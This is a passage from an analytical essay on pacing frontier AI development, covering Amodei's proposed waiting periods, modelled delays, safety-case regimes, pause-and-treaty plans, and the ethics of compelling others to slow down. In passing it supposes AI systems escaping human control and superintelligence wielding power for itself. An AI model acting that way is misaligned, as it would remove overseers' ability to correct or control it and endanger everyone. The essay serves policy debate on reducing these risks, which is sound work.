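The outline also includes a waiting period, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency lengthen that substantially.

### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost at once. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the day of the September essay that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. It also reported that Amodei wanted an exemption from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Three days later, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing is not the same as stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also called for a slowdown that weekend.

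Altman gave a reason for pacing that appeals to people who care more about progress than about extinction. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. On this argument, pacing helps progress, because a disaster or a loss of public trust could set AI back by much more than a year of caution would. This gives companies a selfish reason to slow down, but it justifies only as much slowing as customers, investors and voters demand, which could be far less than safety work needs.

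The American government preferred a voluntary arrangement. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump acknowledged some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, spoke as if the matter were settled.

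The accord includes evaluators similar to those in Amodei's first step, but none of the measures that would slow anyone down. His request for a law has fared worse so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

China objected to how the offer was framed. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and had asked for continued limits on selling China advanced chips. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that fear-mongering and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi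 Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what China's cooperation on safety would look like if the United States seeks it while restricting China's access to chips.

There are some signs that the two governments could deal with each other anyway. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. After a Chinese state visit to Washington in September, Amodei welcomed a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. The hotline doesn't slow AI development, but an agreement to slow it would need similar channels.

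### What Anthropic has done by itself

Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. It describes this as an experiment, and Amodei says the period may grow. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

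Both delays are short. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is well below the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, and takes the gap as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. It used the postponement to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not satisfactory by January.

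Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's proposal would barely slow AI. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrects the figure to 85 and repeats that the driver should stop the car. Häggström assumes six further generations of Anthropic's Claude models once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks, and the actual delay would be shorter still.

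### Why a waiting period gains so little time

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of these measures with its model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of it. Lifland reports the median delay to the full automation of AI research, when an AI system matches the best human researchers, and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
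|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) extended the estimates to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the same model as Lifland, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence.

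These delays are small because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Outside evaluators found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, researchers would lose only about a week of progress in 14 days without any AI help, and the rule takes away only the newest model.

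An example with invented numbers shows how waiting periods add up. Suppose that each new generation of models takes six months of research at today's speed, and that using a new generation in research doubles the speed. With no waiting period, the first new generation arrives in month 6, the second in month 9, the third in month 10.5, and the fifth in month 11.6. If researchers must instead wait two months before using each generation, they work at half the possible speed for two months after the first one arrives. The second generation therefore arrives one month late, and the delay grows with each later generation.

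| Waiting period | Fifth generation arrives | Delay | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 11.6 | none | 30 |
| Half a month | month 12.6 | 1 month | 37.5 |
| 2 months | month 15 | 3.4 months | 52 |
| 6 months | month 19.5 | 7.9 months | 78 |
| 12 months | month 24 | 12.4 months | 114 |

The delay grows with each generation because a two-month wait holds up more progress when research is faster. Lifland's estimates show the same pattern, with a waiting period delaying the later milestone more than the earlier one. This is also why Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Without the waiting period, the generations in the example would come faster and faster and all arrive by month 12. The waiting period prevents this because nobody can use a model until two months after it exists.

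A wait delays research less when AI contributes less to it. If each generation makes research a quarter faster instead of doubling its speed, a two-month wait delays it by about 12 days.

Anthropic's rule covers only research aimed at making models more capable, so safety researchers may use a new model on the day it is ready. If AI speeds up their work as much as it speeds up capability work, a two-month wait lets them finish 73 percent more safety work before the fifth generation arrives, although it arrives only 3.4 months late. The estimates of delay leave out this effect, which the last column of the table shows in months of work at today's speed. A waiting period that exempts safety work is therefore a differential measure in Bostrom's sense, since it holds back capability work while safety work continues.

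The size of this benefit depends on how much AI helps safety research. If it doesn't help at all, the extra 3.4 months allow only 29 percent more safety work. If safety researchers also have to wait, and depend entirely on AI systems, they do no more safety work per generation than without the rule. The benefit also depends on people being able to trust a new model to do safety research before they finish checking whether it is safe.

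Postponing pretraining by six weeks delays danger even less than the 14-day wait would, because it holds up one training run while research continues. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms drive most progress, a run that starts in January will use methods that a November run would have lacked, so the company makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

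All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. The estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait are also generous, because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait.

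### Waiting for proof of safety

A stricter version of pacing lets a company continue only if it can show that its next step is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes the usual form. A company that wants to deploy a model writes a safety case, an argument that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors find it unconvincing, development halts until the company has met their concerns. Amodei's fifth principle is similar, in that he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

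This seems the most natural way to put DTD into practice, because it ties the speed of capability work to the progress of safety work. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, rejects it for now, although the project had judged that requiring convincing safety cases could greatly lower the risk.

Westover's main doubt is whether the cases would be convincing. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling argument that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. He thinks companies would probably continue dangerously with a stamp of approval. Since nobody can write down what a good case looks like, regulators could also favour some companies over others.

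He would object even if the auditors were perfect, because a rival or a criminal could steal a company's methods or an undeployed model and use them. He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, which fails if the brakes take longer to work than the driver expected. He thinks a company shows other companies and governments that it is serious by slowing down today, not by promising to stop later. A pause that nobody could schedule in advance might also leave too little time to negotiate an agreement.

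Instead he wants simple limits immediately. One option is to set the waiting period at six months, so that companies could not use a model for AI research until six months after it was made. Others would bar companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, or limit the computing power they use for it to a tenth of the level at the end of 2026, or to zero. These rules have the advantage that somebody can check them without judging whether a model is safe. In the invented example, the six-month wait delays the fifth generation by nearly eight months.

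Westover's objection to safety cases also applies to his own plan. A simple limit can start without a science of risk assessment, but deciding when to lift it requires the same judgment that he thinks auditors can't yet make. He partly accepts this, since he wants governments to make broad judgments about the right pace and researchers to develop the missing science during the slowdown. Until that science exists, development continues under a safety case that auditors can be talked into accepting, whereas a fixed limit slows it. Westover lists the risk of pausing too long among the smaller problems with safety cases, and a fixed limit carries the same risk.

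### Pausing now and seeking a treaty

Lifland's first choice goes further than any waiting period. He thinks AI companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He thinks the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down, which in Westover's version of this fallback include sabotage.

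Unlike the unilateral slowdowns that critics usually attack, the plan's pause is meant to be an opening offer. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, a rival would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the offer could stay open for some months before the United States lost its lead. If no deal came, the United States would have lost part of the lead that the fallback depends on, and an overhang of chips might have built up. China's reaction in September suggests that the talks would be hard, at least while export controls remain, although China was responding to an essay that asked it for restraint and offered it little.

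The most ambitious proposal is a treaty. Lifland and Westover would both consider Plan S, a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025. It would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until people can do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to verify that members comply. People could keep using existing AI applications. The treaty is a severe form of the slowing half of DTD, aimed at one technology and with no fixed end.

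The treaty's drafters concede that it would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They also concede that it would create some routes to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. They accept these drawbacks because they consider racing towards superintelligence more dangerous. Carlsmith's point about algorithms bears on whether the treaty would hold. Chips are fairly easy to count, but research is harder to monitor because it needs only people and a modest number of computers, and every improvement in methods would let the permitted training runs produce more capable models.

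### How much delay safety work needs

Amodei's estimate in September was "an extra year or two". Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, even allowing for the help that AI systems might give safety researchers. The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Likely delay | Delay the proposer thinks safety work needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | 2 to 3 days | a year or two |
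| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 2 to 5 weeks | a year or two |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | 2 to 5 months | a year or two |
| Westover's six-month wait, as a stopgap | longer than Amodei's | until a science of building AI safely exists |
| Lifland's pause and international deal | as long as the deal lasts | many years |
| Plan S | no fixed limit | until superintelligence can be built safely |

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's pacing proposals would not gain the year or two he asks for. They are right about the waiting period at its starting length, but less clearly right about the whole plan, which lets an agency lengthen the wait and lets the government block models outright. In the invented example, though, gaining a year takes a wait of about a year, so the agency would have to extend the wait to several times its starting length. Amodei could also answer that the amount of safety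 work done matters most, and that a wait that doesn't slow safety work helps more than the calendar time gained would suggest.

The larger disagreement is about how much safety work remains. Amodei says that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz describes this as a belief that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough, and complains that Amodei gives no argument for it. Lifland's group does not think people are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. In the worked example, if protection takes 8 units of safety work, done at one unit a year, the danger has to be delayed by three years. If it takes 20 units, the delay has to be 15 years, or 7.5 even with safety work going 60 percent faster.

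No country can gain that much time alone. If the American lead is four to eight months, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a 60 to 90 day wait just about fits inside it. Amodei's year or two is longer than the lead, unless export controls extend it or China slows down too. In November he says little about coordination with China, and Lifland infers that he thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough. By Amodei's own estimate of the time safety work needs, it probably wouldn't be, and the third step of his September plan matters most.

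## What would justify restricting other people's work

Any slowdown long enough to match Amodei's or Lifland's estimates has to include companies and countries that would rather continue. DTD identifies which changes in speed would make people safer. It doesn't address whether a developer may slow its own work, or the further question of whether anyone may make other developers slow down.

Hardly anyone disputes that a developer may slow its own work. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump's adviser David Sacks told him to go ahead and stop pretending that he needed anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). An agreement among companies is more complicated. Competition law restricts such agreements because they can harm customers who never joined them. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust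 exemption to defense bill*).

### What compulsion requires

Justifying restrictions on other people's work takes four further premises. The first is that the work seriously endangers people who have not agreed to the danger. A mountaineer may risk his own life, but a company whose AI system might escape its control puts everyone at risk. People who die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured did not agree to a delay either, but most laws and moral views treat creating a new danger more strictly than postponing a new benefit. Someone who rejects that distinction would require a greater danger to justify a restriction.

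The delay must also change the order in which the technologies arrive. In the earlier example with three developers, B gained no time by slowing down while A continued. A regulator who forced B to slow down would have restricted B without protecting anyone. So the case for restricting one company usually depends on restricting the companies ahead of it, and on someone using the extra time for safety work.

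Restricting other people's work is justified only if no milder measure would be enough. If 60 percent more safety work would finish the protection in time, a government should pay for that work instead of restricting anyone. Restriction is easier to justify when more money wouldn't speed up the safety work enough, for example because the research steps have to happen in sequence. Paying developers to stop is another milder option, but Bostrom doubted in 2002 that anyone could buy the agreement of every irresponsible country, because each has a reason to bargain for more money.

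Finally, whoever imposes the restriction needs the authority to do so. A company has no right to sabotage a rival's data centre, even if it correctly believes the rival is reckless.

### Bostrom's case for force

Bostrom accepts compulsion in section 9.3 of the 2002 paper, just before he defines DTD. He imagines that a leading laboratory has built an assembler, a machine that makes complicated objects atom by atom. Designs for destructive nanobots may already be on the internet, and a reliable defence would be much harder to build. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, because most of the research is public. Bostrom concludes that the only option is to stop assemblers from spreading until defences are in place.

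The regulation Bostrom proposes would temporarily limit the uses of assemblers and add thorough monitoring, but would not ban them. Other countries would first try to persuade any country that refused to join, and if that failed, they would threaten or use force. Bostrom counts a decision to develop the technology without enough regulation as an act of aggression. He thinks it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions.

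He also says the intervention should be no greater than necessary, and that it may be right to compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom bear little responsibility for what their leaders did. He wants the public to discuss such cases long in advance, because democracies can't act decisively without some public support, and the first visible demonstration of the danger might be the catastrophe itself.

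The example shows that Bostrom, who proposed the principle, did not think speeding up protection was always enough. But it only partly applies to AI. In it, failing to act would very probably cause an existential catastrophe, whereas experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Bostrom also sets a loose standard for who may act, since he lets a powerful country or a coalition act alone when the world can't agree in time. And the countries with the strongest AI developers have nuclear weapons, so attacking one could cause the kind of catastrophe the attacker hoped to prevent.

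### Standing powers of enforcement

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom goes beyond a single emergency and considers permanent powers for cases DTD can't solve, where protection stays much harder to build than the weapon. Two powers would cover most of these cases. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital security interests conflict.

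Bostrom's example of extreme policing is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers review the recordings it flags and can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He thinks governments might have to build such a system before they need it, because that would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He notes that one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would, in theory, be enough for global governance, even if its means were not fully legitimate.

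Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers, and he lists serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology took hold there, a rival system might never get the chance to show that something better was possible.

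Restricting AI today would require far less than this. Only a few companies can train the strongest models, so inspectors could watch large data centres and leave private citizens alone. Enforcement gets harder as training methods improve. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips, and the number falls to a third each year. After five years it takes about 400 chips, which many companies and universities own, and after ten years it takes two. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a slowdown, but a short delay would still need much less policing than a long one. Anyone who wants mild enforcement therefore has a reason to speed up protective work, so that the delay can be short.

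### Does funding have a moral advantage?

People who support only the speeding half can argue that funding safety research coerces nobody, apart from the slight compulsion involved if the money comes from taxes. Researchers can turn down a grant, and anyone who thinks the research is useless can ignore it. A restriction makes people give up work they have chosen, under threat of fines or worse. A regulator's mistake also spreads further than a funder's, because it stops everyone's work instead of just wasting the funder's own money.

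Restrictions may also concentrate power, which is the worry behind Buterin's preference for decentralised defence. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks this matters especially for AI because the basic problem with superintelligence is the power it gives its user or itself. Even a perfectly obedient system could therefore do enormous damage in the wrong hands. If he is right, a government that stops everyone else's work but continues its own may be more dangerous than the race it ended. A restriction is easier to defend if it also binds the enforcer, as Buterin's pause button would.

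One reply is that developers also impose risks on other people. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post compares continued development to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the risk. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, far more than governments accept from any other industry. A one-in-a-billion chance amounts to about eight expected deaths, and in that case the developers' freedom probably matters more.

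Protective technologies can threaten liberty too. In 2002 Bostrom wanted people to pursue surveillance as vigorously as possible because it makes rules easier to enforce. He admitted in a note that dictators could use it, and hoped that citizens would also be able to watch the agencies that watch them. A government that develops mass surveillance to catch bioterrorists is speeding up a protective technology, but it may restrict its citizens far more than a cap on a few companies' training runs would. Slowing dangerous technology can also be entirely voluntary. The moral objection is to coercion, which either approach can involve or avoid.

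Sometimes there is also no protection to fund. Nielsen considers "dominant recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and easy ways to cause a catastrophe that are extremely hard to defend against regardless of what else people have invented. If somebody could easily make a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that leads to it. Nielsen finds that example implausible but thinks something like an easily made self-replicating nanobot is plausible.

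Restricting dangerous AI work still requires a higher standard of proof than funding safety research. A funder needs only a reasonable hope that the research will help, while a regulator has to establish all four premises.

### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse, which Sandberg used to compare funding with bans, is also a reason to distrust anyone who acts alone, even with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models several people who each want the common good and judge a project independently, with random errors. Suppose that five laboratories could each launch a project whose true value is −1, and that their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each laboratory has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the project beneficial, so the chance that at least one does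 is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 percent. With ten laboratories it is 82 percent, although none is selfish or biased towards acting.

The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the veto in the United Nations Security Council. For five decision-makers, and projects worth −1 or +1, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project is stopped |
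|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can launch it | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one of the five can block it | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |

A lone developer who wants to go ahead should therefore treat the others' restraint as evidence that they are mistaken. In one of the paper's calculations, if any of four people could start a project alone, each should go ahead only if it looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent, and the original paper agrees that sufficiently rational people can correct for it. The model also leaves out AI companies' profits from going ahead, which make overconfidence more likely. However, the companies share many methods and assumptions, so their errors may be similar. If so, extra developers add less risk than the model implies, and a majority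 vote among them corrects fewer mistakes.

Whether the curse applies to a lone actor who wants to stop AI depends largely on what that actor controls. A company that pauses its own work blocks nobody else, so the curse is not an argument against a unilateral pause. It applies to a body that can veto everyone's work. Buterin's pause button would require three signatures each week to keep AI running. If each signer had a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, the chance that at least one refused would be about 40 percent. That risk might still be acceptable, because people can reverse a week's halt but may be unable to reverse the launch of a dangerous system.

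The curse also counts against the lone state in section 9.3. If several states could attack a foreign AI project, the one that attacks will tend to be the one that most overestimates the danger. This matters little in Bostrom's nanotechnology example, because everyone can see the danger, but it matters a great deal when experts disagree.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information, adjusting one's own judgment for the unilateralist's curse, or deferring to laws, customs or a majority vote. They admit it is unclear who should vote. A vote among those able to carry out a project excludes people who could have acquired the ability but decided against it, as well as everyone else the project would affect. A vote among leading AI companies would exclude both groups. National laws can also recreate the curse between countries, since the country that judges a project most favourably is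 the most likely to allow it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes a point that Bostrom and colleagues concede, that history doesn't clearly support this deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably disagreed with leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. In one such failure, Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. For AI, the stronger answer is that some mistakes would be irreversible, and a good average record is little reassurance if one of them could kill everyone.

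### Who should set the pace

The question of who should have the authority to slow AI became practical in 2026, because the best-known plan for doing so came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants AI to slow down but does not want Amodei to decide how. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned stock market listing. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require every company to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows.

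Karpf's most specific criticism is of the outside evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He doubts that evaluators could stay independent if the company's funders paid them well, or match its staff if nobody paid them well. He thinks they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

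In his newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) proposes strictly enforced liability instead. He expects that companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay whenever their products hacked a website. One advantage is that nobody has to choose a pace. But companies pay only after the harm, so liability deters poorly when the harm would destroy both the company and its victims.

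Restricting companies by law answers much of Karpf's objection. Amodei committed only his own company, Anthropic, and called on governments to bind the others, which respects the difference between restraining oneself and restraining other people. If a public agency appointed the evaluators and paid them from a levy on the companies, Anthropic would not control their salaries, although its better-paid jobs might still tempt them.

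Making a company's proposed rules law does not remove the suspicion that the company wrote them to suit itself. Terry describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposals on all his competitors. Some of these proposals probably favor his company more than others. Compulsory testing adds little burden for a company that already tests, but a waiting period before using a new model in research most restricts the company with the strongest models. Legislators can check whom each rule burdens without having to decide whether Amodei is sincere.

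Governments may not want to restrict AI development. Saunders reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and said that the companies are responsible for making AI safe. In TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, the vice-president describes companies that want the government to act. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* concedes that people now rely mostly on faith in the laboratories, but opposes imposing standards yet because policymakers might design them badly. This objection applies more to detailed safety standards than to a simple waiting period, which takes less skill to write. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could today, with little preparation, require its companies to pace development.

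A national law also covers only one country. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a certain capability are developed within a given jurisdiction, and suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules. Congress has clear authority over American companies, but a delay longer than the American lead over China needs China's agreement, because no existing body has the authority to impose a delay on both countries.
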